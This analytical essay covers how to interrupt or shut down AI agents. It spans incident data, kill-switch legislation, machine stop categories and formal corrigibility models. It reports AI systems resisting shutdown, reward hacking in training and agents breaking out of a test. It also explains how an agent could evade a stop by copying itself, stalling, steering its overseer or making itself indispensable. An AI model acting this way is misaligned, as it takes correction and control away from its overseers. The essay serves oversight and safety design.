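In August, OpenAI chose to partially stop work on Astra, a model it was developing. It reported on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools, where development continued.

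The pause applied only to work that fell short of the controls, so that work could resume once it met them. By contrast, OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI had grounds for suspicion but no firm finding, and it chose a measure between continuing development and halting it.

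This fits Newman's argument about hesitation, because a milder stop takes less evidence to justify. But OpenAI judged its own evidence and chose its own remedy, and a company in that position can use a mild stop to delay a harsh one. Perez finds the same weakness in many of the legal rules, which let the regulated company decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has also partly stopped its own work. In August it disclosed that it had rolled back some of Mythos Preview's training in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how the training scored it. In April it had frozen some of its training environments. It announced neither step at the time. Miles's story has no equivalent of a rollback, since the owner can turn the robot off but cannot return it to an earlier state.

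Axios reported that OpenAI has a 30-minute procedure for agents already at work. An alert goes to a human responder, who pauses the activity unless the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases.

The procedure combines a soft stop with a hard one. Automatic shutdown is faster, which matters if an agent can do serious damage in less than half an hour, but nobody checks for a false alarm first. It is reasonable only where waiting is likely to do more harm than a needless shutdown.

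### What 1,400 incidents show

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to study how often anyone stops a harmful system, which three prominent cases cannot show. The October 4 version of his article starts from 1,480 incidents between 2003 and May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the other 1,400.

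For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez used fixed rules to resolve differences between their answers and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016, for instance, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as having no stop.

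The other 241 incidents break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The mechanism closest to Miles's button is the rarest, and it worked in fewer than 3 percent of all the incidents.

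The stops also varied greatly in extent. In 2019, US regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two crashes. In 2021, California suspended one company's permit to test cars without drivers. An Italian court ruled in 2020 that the delivery company Deliveroo had to change how it ranked its riders. Perez counts each of these as one stop because he recorded who or what intervened but not how much of the system's activity ended. His data are good evidence that institutions make most of the stops, but they cannot show what share of the stops were partial.

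### What was missing

Every incident in the collection could, at least in principle, have been stopped. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, something needed to stop it was missing, usually legal or institutional authority. For example, American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew, and no institution existed to review or suspend it. In other cases the technology was missing. A Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky.

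The balance between the two depends heavily on the kind of harm and on how independently the system acts:

| Type of harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that only return an output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
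| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

For the agents in the stop-button scenario, the problem has so far been mostly technical, but this conclusion rests on only 35 cases, more than half of which involved vehicles or robots. The physical-harm cases are also mixed. In 18 of the 51 that lacked a technical means of stopping the system, the system was a chatbot or something similar, and the harm was mostly self-harm or the result of medical advice.

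Of the agentic systems, 32 percent were stopped, compared with 23 percent of systems that assist a decision and 18 percent of the rest. Perez does not know whether the difference is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because such machines are more dangerous.

He found shutdown resistance in only two incidents. In 2022, a driverless taxi from the company Cruise pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The term describes conduct, so both incidents can count without evidence that the system was trying to stay on. The collection ends before the attack on Hugging Face.

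### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of the incidents that Perez kept, but on the feasibility of a stop in only 60 percent. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. The finding that 80 percent of incidents had no stop is therefore considerably more reliable than the account of what was missing.

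Two models that agree may be making the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He picked harder cases, so the error rate across the whole collection could be much lower. He wrote the rules for settling disagreements after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the full set.

The division between law and technology depends more on one coding decision than on any of this. Perez classed harms from deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms as cases of missing authority, because he thought they chiefly lacked a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. He also recorded that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave that more weight would class many of these cases as technological instead. The stop-button scenario hardly applies to them, since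 turning off the model that made a deepfake does not remove the deepfake.

The database also limits what the 80 percent figure can show. It collects things that went wrong, so a stop that quietly prevented harm is unlikely to appear, and it leans towards recent and visible incidents. The figure describes reported incidents and does not estimate the chance that an attempt to stop an AI system will fail.

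### What enacted law provides

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, including several laws not yet in force. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. Of those seven, only three apply that requirement to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on information systems, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

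The few binding provisions include measures short of shutting a system down. Under China's 2023 rules, the provider of a generative AI service must stop generating and spreading illegal content once it discovers it. The provider can limit or suspend the account of a user who breaks the law, and regulators can suspend the whole service if the provider refuses to make corrections. These rules are for controlling information, but they distinguish between stopping an output, a user and a service. In Vietnam, developers and providers must repair, temporarily suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can order a suspension, a recall or a new assessment.

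Korea's law comes closer to a single off switch. The head of any central government agency can call for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because so many officials hold the power and no institution coordinates them.

The EU's AI Act mentions a "stop" button in Article 14(4)(e), which requires providers of high-risk systems to make it possible for a human overseer to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it. The overseer can interrupt it with the button or "a similar procedure", which must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". This wording allows a long shutdown sequence like a chemical plant's as well as a red button. The Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one.

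Under the Act, the deployer (the organisation using the system) must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must inform the provider and the national authority. No public authority can use the stop button itself, but the national authority can restrict, withdraw or recall systems. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require the provider to do the same, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

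Perez notes that the Act specifies the order in which these parties notify one another but not the order in which they act, and it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. The duty to act can also fall on the wrong company, because a firm that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system becomes the provider, even if the original company still runs the model.

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include commitments to delay or withhold a model, but none provides for stopping one that is already running. OpenAI's 30-minute procedure is therefore more specific than its published framework. Microsoft's 2022 standard asks developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off individual features, and how long each change would take to reach every user.

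### From full shutdown to graduated measures

American proposals since 2024 have moved away from the single switch, though their names still suggest one. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and shutting down the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would do this and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill addressed the harm a shutdown can do, but it did not require any milder measure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

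The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is more graded than its title. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
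- shut the system down.

The June order to Anthropic called for something close to the third, and the company's new classifier eventually stopped one pattern of use.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes a requirement to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut [AI systems] down". The bill itself would not directly require the ability to throttle. It places throttling in a separate "graduated deployment-corrections framework", along with restricting single capabilities and reverting to an earlier version of the system. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider making companies adopt such a framework, but could decide against it.

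The Secretary could also order a company to take action proportionate to an incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating records, warn users who might be affected, and confirm that it had complied, which the Secretary would then verify. The order would stay in force during an appeal, and defying it could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

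The emergency power would often come late, because the Secretary could use it only after determining that an incident had occurred, such as sabotage of a shutdown order, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people. The graduated framework would apply earlier, on evidence of a credible risk, but it is optional. Arnold and Scheutz's objection that the button comes too late therefore still applies to the emergency power, which would be compulsory.

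The bill also fits the summer's cases poorly. It excludes anything that happens within "structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test when they broke out. Lawyers could argue over whether the test was still controlled at that point. The bill covers only companies that offer the system to others, and Astra was in development when OpenAI restricted it. The bill also sets no conditions for turning a system back on.

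Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23, according to the official U.S. House record, and it went to a subcommittee. It had not become law when Perez revised his article in October. In early December, Wiblin judged in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Congress did not yet have the votes to pass comparable rules over a presidential veto.

### California after the veto

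Newsom returned to the idea on September 18, 2026, with an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. The order did not itself require anyone to install a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists among the order's items a kill switch for the most advanced models, which would revive SB 1047's full shutdown and add an independent organisation to check continually that it worked.

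The experts' report proposes letting officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an account by Anadolu Agency. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency office would investigate after each order.

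Compared with the House bill, this proposal lets officials act before damage occurs, and it includes a rule for ending the stop. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would step in as a fallback when a company refused to contain its own system. Developers would have to show that they could shut down their models, and they would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

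In both proposals, "kill switch" now refers to a range of measures. The drafters have defined the degrees of stopping more fully than the evidence each degree requires. Of the four American and European texts compared here, only the California report has a clear rule for lifting a stop order. Anthropic and OpenAI had to work out such terms themselves in the summer.

None of California's recommendations was law at the start of December. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported that Newsom said on November 23 he wanted legislation within 30 days. On December 1 he announced plans for another executive order to prepare state agencies for laws he expected to pass within months. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into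 law. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli said he thought a special session in December was unlikely. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on December 7 and then adjourn until January 4, the day Becerra takes office.

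## What a graded account of interruptibility must specify

The AI Kill Switch Act lists four measures that a company would have to be able to take, but an order to take one of them, such as suspending an agent, would not settle whether the agent may finish its current step, whether the agents it has started must also stop, or who may turn it back on. A graded account of interruptibility, which describes several kinds and degrees of stop instead of a single off switch, must answer these questions. It must also set a time limit, define a safe state, give rules for what the agent may do and say while it stops, and list what people must preserve.

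Machine builders already have part of such an account.

### Stop categories for machines

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. They differ in what happens to the power supply of the actuators, the parts that make a machine move. According to Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, which covers the European version, they work as follows:

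- Category 0 cuts the power at once, wherever the machine happens to be in its movement.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Cutting the power is not always the quickest way to stop a machine. A heavy drum may coast for some time after its motor loses power, but the motor could brake it if the power stayed on for a few more seconds.

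Builders choose the categories in advance. JVL's *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, a manual for electric motors, says that under the standard, a risk assessment and the machine's function determine which categories a builder must provide, and a stop command overrides a start command. wenglor's *Stop Category* says categories 0 and 1 may be used in the event of danger, but category 2 only for changes of operating mode. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, which describes a similar American standard, puts emergency stops in category 1 and says a machine must be reset to its initial state after a category 0 stop.

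Designers of AI agents could copy the scheme's practice of deciding in advance which stop suits each danger, and its rule against using the mildest stop in an emergency. The rest of the scheme is harder to transfer.

### Stopping a transfer of 10,000 records

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, in batches of 500. It deletes each record from the old database after copying it to the new one. At the end of each batch, it updates an index that other software uses to find customers. It has also started a second agent, which emails customers whose records have moved, and scheduled a job that will delete the old database at midnight. The order to stop comes when it has moved 6,200 records.

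At that moment, 6,000 records are in the new database and correctly indexed. Another 200 are in the new database, but the index still points to the old one, so other software cannot find those customers. The remaining 3,800 are in the old database, which will disappear at midnight.

| Stop | The transfer | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | The agent loses its access at once, and 200 customers stay unreachable until somebody repairs the index | The email agent carries on, and the midnight job deletes 3,800 records unless somebody cancels it |
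| Category 1 | The agent finishes the batch (6,500 moved) or reverses it (6,000 moved), then loses its access | The agent can stop the email agent and cancel the midnight job before it loses its access |
| Category 2 | The agent finishes or reverses the batch, then waits with its access intact | The agent can stop the email agent and cancel the job, but it can also start them again |

Category 1 looks best, but the choice depends on why the company gave the order. If the company only needs the server for something else, the agent should finish the batch. If the agent has been putting wrong addresses into the records, finishing would damage 300 more. Reversing the batch is no safer if the fault is in how the agent writes. The company should then use category 0, cancel the midnight job itself and have a different program repair the index.

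Engineers can design systems so that category 0 does less harm. Many databases can treat a group of changes as a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If one transaction covered each batch, including the index, a sudden stop would automatically undo the 200 records. Similarly, according to Perez, engineers commonly design a chemical plant's automatic shutdown system so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state.

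### Where the comparison with machines fails

The IEC categories work because a machine's movement depends on a power supply that the operator can cut. An AI agent has no single supply like this. Perez lists six places where people can interrupt an agent, and something can continue after a stop at any of them.

| Site | Effect of a stop there | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
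| The model | It produces no new output | Instructions that it has already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program retries or finds another tool | Deployer |
| The server running the agent's program | The program stops there | The program can start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The servers running the model | The model stops answering requests | The program, with requests to tools under way | Model provider |
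| The processors | Nobody can use the withheld hardware | Processors already in use, since export controls cover buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment goes off | Effects on other systems | Utility or data centre |

The attack on Hugging Face revealed another site, the software store through which OpenAI's agents communicated. Perez found no law or policy that provides for stopping an agent at several sites at once.

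Copying and delegation defeat category 0 because an immediate stop at one site may leave the activity running at another. Under category 1, the system slows itself down. Engineers can leave this to a machine's controller, which has nothing to gain by failing to do it, but an agent with a reason to finish its task could use the few seconds this takes to start a copy of itself. Category 2 gives such an agent even more opportunity because the agent keeps its access throughout the pause.

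An order to stop an agent should therefore name both the activity to stop and the sites where it must be stopped. Withdrawing write access to the old database would stop the agent's deletions but not the emails. Ending the session would stop the transfer, but the email agent would continue unless the order covered everything the first agent had started. If the wrong addresses came from a fault in the model's training, people might also have to halt or roll back the training run, or the next version could repeat the mistake.

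### Time limits and safe states

For a controlled stop, the overseer has to set a time limit. If the agent moves ten records a second, it needs 30 seconds to finish the batch or about 20 to reverse it. A limit of 60 seconds would be enough for either, with time left to cancel the midnight job. When the limit expires, a program outside the agent's control should withdraw the agent's access whether or not it has finished, so that the agent can gain at most a minute by stalling.

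The overseer also needs evidence beyond the agent's assurance that the stop is complete, because the agent may be wrong or have a reason to mislead. The overseer can use server and database logs to establish whether the email agent is still running and whether the midnight job still exists.

The EU's AI Act does not define "safe state", but for the records job it can easily be defined as a state in which every record is in exactly one database, the index points to the right database, and no process will change either database without a new order. The job can meet this definition if it stops at 6,000 or 6,500 records, but not at 6,200. The definition does not cover emails that customers have already received. Perez calls such effects the blind spot of stopping, because no interruption at any site reverses them.

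A general definition is much harder to give. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes the ideal as an agent that stops influencing the world and responsibly returns control to the user. These aims can conflict. An agent that runs an electricity network cannot responsibly stop influencing it until somebody else is ready to take over, so its safe state depends partly on the people around it.

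### Finishing, reporting and objecting

Between obeying instantly and fighting, there are several responses that an overseer might reasonably permit.

An agent may finish a step that would do harm if left half done, but only if its designers marked the step as indivisible before the shutdown order came. Otherwise, the agent could describe any unfinished work as indivisible. Designers also have to keep such steps short. A batch of 500 records takes at most 50 seconds, but an agent that treated all 10,000 as one batch could delay shutdown for almost 17 minutes.

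The agent should have a duty to report what it has finished, what it has left undone and which other processes it has started. The overseer should check this report against the logs.

Objecting is acceptable if it does not delay the stop. An agent that thinks the transfer should continue can say so after it has stopped. A warning about the effects of stopping has to come before the stop. If the midnight job will delete 3,800 records, the overseer needs to hear that while the agent can still cancel the job.

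Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows the model to voice disagreement and to decline work it finds unethical, as a conscientious objector would, but not to express disagreement through deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown. OpenAI's late-2025 Model Spec forbids models from adopting self-preservation or the avoidance of shutdown as goals. It also calls for an agreed scope for highly autonomous work, including a time by which the agent must stop unless somebody confirms a new scope. Under either text, the records agent would be allowed to argue against the order but not to hide a copy of itself to finish the job.

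Writing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Perez notes that in the experiment with the list of maths problems, most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the researchers moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. He concludes that an instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

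For the same reason, he would not let the agent decide whether it must obey an order. A separate system should check who sent the order and whether that person may give it, and then enforce it. This would deal with the stranger who used the owner's display name. Models would also no longer need to do the signature check that some of them failed to complete in the tests by Biyani and colleagues.

### What to preserve and who may restart

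Investigators in the records case would need the agent's instructions, the model version, the logs, and copies of both databases from the time of the stop. A hard stop can destroy some of this evidence. Perez warns that cutting the power may corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct events. The system should therefore copy its logs to another machine while the agent works, so that nobody has to delay a hard stop to save them.

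The law covers this only in part. The House bill's duty to preserve weights and records is not yet law. Perez found one partial equivalent among rules in force. China's 2026 measures on human-like chat services require a provider to store the relevant records when it limits or stops a service because of a major security threat.

The people who can stop a system need not be the people who can restart it. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. An AI company could likewise let many people pause an agent but only a few trained people restart it. They should have evidence that the fault is fixed before they restart it. The records agent might first move one batch, with somebody checking every address, and then move the rest.

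The PAUSE Act, a 2026 California bill that did not become law, specified how a system could restart after a very mild stop. If a user showed signs of crisis, a companion chatbot would have had to stay silent until a human moderator reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, so Perez objects that the decision would have stayed inside the company.

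### Obedience, vigilance and caution

These elements tell designers what to write down, but not whether the result keeps people in control. Carey and Everitt provide definitions for testing that, at least for a single off switch. In their model, an agent acts, a human gives an instruction H, and the agent acts again. H = 0 is an order to shut down, and S = 0 means that the system and any agents it has created have shut down. U is the value of the outcome to the human, with 0 as an acceptable level. The model has three conditions:

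Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Vigilance: H = 0 whenever E[U | I] < E[U if S = 0 | I]

Caution: E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0

Here I is what the human knows at the time, and do(H = 0) means that someone gives the shutdown order, even in circumstances where the agent had no reason to expect it. Vigilance means that the human orders a shutdown whenever it would be better than letting the agent continue. Caution, or safe shutdown, means that stopping the agent does no harm on average.

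An agent that meets all three conditions is beneficial, meaning that its expected value to the human is at least 0. The human orders a stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the agent obeys. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as by stopping the agent every time, and caution ensures that stopping it every time has an expected value of at least 0.

Requiring caution as well as obedience prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that nobody would want to switch it off. The records agent could obey every order to stop and still make itself indispensable by leaving the midnight job in place when nobody else knows about it. Stopping the agent would then lose 3,800 records.

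Carey and Everitt also prove a result about non-obstruction, a test that considers what would happen if people changed their minds. An agent passes if people would then be at least as well off as if it had shut down. For changes that leave the human vigilant, an agent passes exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and does that instead of what the user ordered. This serves the user well until the user simply wants the chatbot to obey.

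One model of shutdown includes only a single instruction with two values. The rationale is that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down, so solving shutdown is probably the key to solving correction in general. This is convincing for a complete stop, but a paused agent may still be able to resist the next order.

The definitions extend fairly easily to several levels. If k is the level of an order, obedience becomes P(S = k | do(H = k)) = 1 for every k. A vigilant overseer must never choose a level when a stricter one would be better. Suppose letting an agent continue is worth −5, slowing it −1, pausing it 2 and stopping it completely 0. A vigilant overseer with a single switch stops the agent and gets 0, while one with all four levels can pause it and get 2. Slowing it would be a lapse of vigilance.

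Caution then needs to hold only for the complete stop. A vigilant overseer never accepts a level that is worse than a complete stop, so if a complete stop is worth at least 0 on average, so are the levels the overseer accepts. This argument works only if a complete stop remains available.

It also depends on people knowing what is good for them and always choosing it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution refer to the human's true values. If designers could write those values down, they would have much less need for a way to correct the agent.

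### Ranked objectives

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes an agent that would have good reason to behave this way. It has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible side effects.
5. Do the task.

The objectives are ranked by weights with large gaps between them. Suppose the weights are 100, 60, 50, 45 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. Waiting scores 1 on the first objective and acting without approval scores −1, so acting without approval loses 2 × 100 = 200. In this model, acting without approval also means disabling the switch, so it cannot gain on the second objective. The most it could gain elsewhere is 100 for truth, 45 for side effects and 20 for the task, or 165 in all, which is less than 200, so the agent waits.

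The agent waits before every action that needs approval. The records agent would ask 20 times if it counted each batch as an action, but 10,000 times if it counted each record, and with that many requests its overseer would soon stop reading them.

Because "off" ends the whole job permanently, an overseer who dislikes the thirteenth batch cannot refuse that batch and allow the fourteenth. A graded version would have to give the overseer more options, and designers would have to decide how each one counts in the agent's deference score.

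The multi-step version has one graded element, a "control meter" that runs from 0, for full human control, to 1, for none. Designers assign each action a number for how much it erodes control. The agent may not take an action that is expected to raise the meter by more than doing nothing would. The meter captures gradual losses of control that a two-state switch misses, such as when an agent slowly collects passwords. The agent must also pass on the same five objectives to any agents it creates.

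Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance of a violation, but the limit rises with the agent's errors in learning the objectives and in planning. He also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, so testers can certify an agent for a limited period.

### Steering the overseer between levels

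When an overseer has several levels to choose from, an agent can gain by influencing the choice. In the earlier worked case, an agent that persuaded its overseer to pause it instead of shutting it down raised its payoff from 0 to 6. It might do this without lying. The records agent could truthfully warn that a hard stop would make 200 customers unreachable, but leave out that it had been writing wrong addresses.

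Vigilance does not completely rule out manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that an agent could manipulate people and still meet their conditions, as long as it also did enough good. For instance, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

A graded account therefore needs a separate condition that the chance of the overseer choosing a level must not depend on what the agent stands to gain from it. The agent may still change the overseer's mind by reporting facts, because those facts would be the same whatever the agent preferred.

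Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, removes part of the incentive to steer. The agent prepares for each possible order but plans as if its own behaviour could not affect which order comes. With several levels, it would maximise

Σ wₖ E[Rₖ | do(H = k)]

where Rₖ is its reward under level k and wₖ is a fixed weight for that level. Suppose the records agent can use batches of 5,000, which make the finished job worth 10, or batches of 500, which are slower and make it worth 9.8. A hard stop in the middle of a batch leaves half a batch unreachable on average, and each unreachable record subtracts 0.01. If the weights are 0.9 for no stop and 0.1 for a hard stop, small batches are worth 0.9 × 9.8 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 8.57 and large ones 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 25 = 6.5.

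An agent with causal indifference chooses small batches, whereas one with the utility indifference correction plans as if nobody will stop it and chooses large ones. Causal indifference also gives the agent no reason to talk its overseer out of a hard stop, because the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 whatever it says. But Carey and Everitt point out that it also gives the agent no reason to inform the overseer properly.

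Researchers could measure steering with a randomised experiment. They would put the same agent in the same situations, telling it half the time that its score depended on finishing the task and half the time that its score did not. The agent would write a report, and an overseer who did not know what the agent had been told would choose a level. Since the facts are the same in both groups, any consistent difference in the levels chosen would come from the agent's incentive.

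Suppose overseers order a hard stop in 60 percent of cases when the agent has nothing to gain and in 40 percent when it has something to gain, a steering effect of 20 percentage points. With 200 trials in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of about 10 points, so this result would be fairly convincing. Detecting an effect of 3 points would take more than 2,000 trials in each group.

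An agent can also steer through its work by using large batches or keeping the only record of the midnight job, which makes a hard stop more harmful and so less attractive. To test for this, researchers could copy the whole system at random moments, hard-stop each copy and count the lost or unreachable records. If the count is higher when the agent has a reason to keep running, the agent is making itself harder to stop. Neither test would reliably reveal steering by an agent that recognised the experiment, or by one whose preferences came from training and not from what the researchers told it.

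### The costs of more levels

More levels give an agent more room for interpretation. An order to "pause the transfer" may or may not include the email agent, and an order to "slow down" without a rate allows almost any speed. Always following the stricter reading can be unsafe, because an agent that shut itself down immediately would leave the midnight job in place. A better rule is to start nothing new, hold the work in a safe state and ask what the order meant.

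Choosing between levels also takes time. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected most violations three to four steps before they happened. If each step takes two seconds, the overseer has six to eight seconds, which is too little time to compare five options. Designers could avoid this delay by assigning a level to each warning sign in advance, as chemical plants do for readings that cross a limit.

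The most serious drawback of graded interruption is that overseers may choose the mildest level because it is the easiest to defend. Suppose an uninterrupted agent would cause a loss of 100 if the danger is real. A full stop causes a loss of 20 but always prevents the larger loss, while a pause causes a loss of 5 and prevents the larger loss half the time. The pause is the best choice when the chance of danger is between 10 and 30 percent, and the full stop is best above 30 percent. An overseer who chooses the pause at 80 percent faces an expected loss of 5 + 40 = 45 instead of 20.

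Adding the pause therefore helps when the evidence is weak and does harm when people use it to avoid a necessary stop. One remedy is to turn every pause into a full stop after a fixed time unless somebody gives reasons to resume. Another is to adopt the machine builders' rule against using category 2 stops in emergencies.

### Keeping a hard stop available

Defenders of the simple button can reply that a hard stop must remain available whatever the other levels do. ISO 13850, the machine safety standard for emergency stops, supports them by requiring that a single human action start the stop and that the stop override all other functions. The extended version of Carey and Everitt's result also needs a complete stop, because that stop limits the harm from every milder choice.

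This is correct but incomplete, because a hard stop is useful only if people can use it without causing unacceptable harm. At some moments, an immediate halt would wreck a chemical plant or kill a patient receiving CPR from a robot paramedic. For such systems, people can keep available, at most, the strictest stop that the system and its surroundings can survive. Designers can make a stricter stop possible by having a backup ready, or by not giving the agent work that nobody else could take over.

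The stop mechanism also has to be independent of the system it is meant to stop. In 2017, investigators found malicious software called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. An agent that can edit its own stop mechanism poses a similar problem.

People must know about the button and be ready to use it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at Davis station in Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove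 that the campaign worked, but the first shows that a hard stop can be available and still fail because nobody uses it.

Making a stop button conspicuous can also invite misuse. Washington's transit authority once kept the emergency stop buttons on its escalators inconspicuous because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. A company that lets many employees trigger a hard stop must accept some false alarms, which is easier if stopping the agent does little damage.

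### Perez's proposal for stops at several sites

Perez would replace the single kill switch with what he calls plural interruptibility. Every company that controls one of the sites would have to keep the ability to stop an agent there, and use that ability when a competent authority ordered it to. The companies would agree on a plan before deployment, since no company controls all the sites.

He also wants a public agency to have emergency power over infrastructure such as computing providers and model-hosting services. The agency could use it only to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to:

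- identify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users;
- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary;
- set the conditions for restarting and name who may certify that they are met.

Anyone affected could ask for a prompt review. These requirements cover several elements that the existing laws leave out, particularly the rules for restarting.

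Perez proposes that companies using an AI system see how its provider tested it and report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time. If these companies had credible evidence that a stop might be necessary, the authority would have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. This would reduce the provider's control over what the authority knows, although much of the evidence would still come from companies with an interest in keeping the system running.

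He also discusses another proposal, which would reverse the default. Processors would run an AI system only while they held an authorisation that someone had to renew periodically. If nobody renewed it, the system would stop, which would help when people hesitate. This resembles the time limit in OpenAI's Model Spec, but the processor would enforce it. Perez cautions that the proposal's value depends on who renews the authorisation and what evidence they use.

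Coordination is the main difficulty. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, software companies, domain registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A legal duty to cooperate would solve that problem within one country, but an agent's model, program and data may be spread across several countries.

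The companies would also have to act in the right order, and Perez notes that neither SB 1047 nor the House bill specifies that order. In the records job, the model's provider could block the agent's account within seconds. If it did so before anyone cancelled the midnight job, the agent could no longer cancel it, and the company that owned the records would have until midnight to discover the job.
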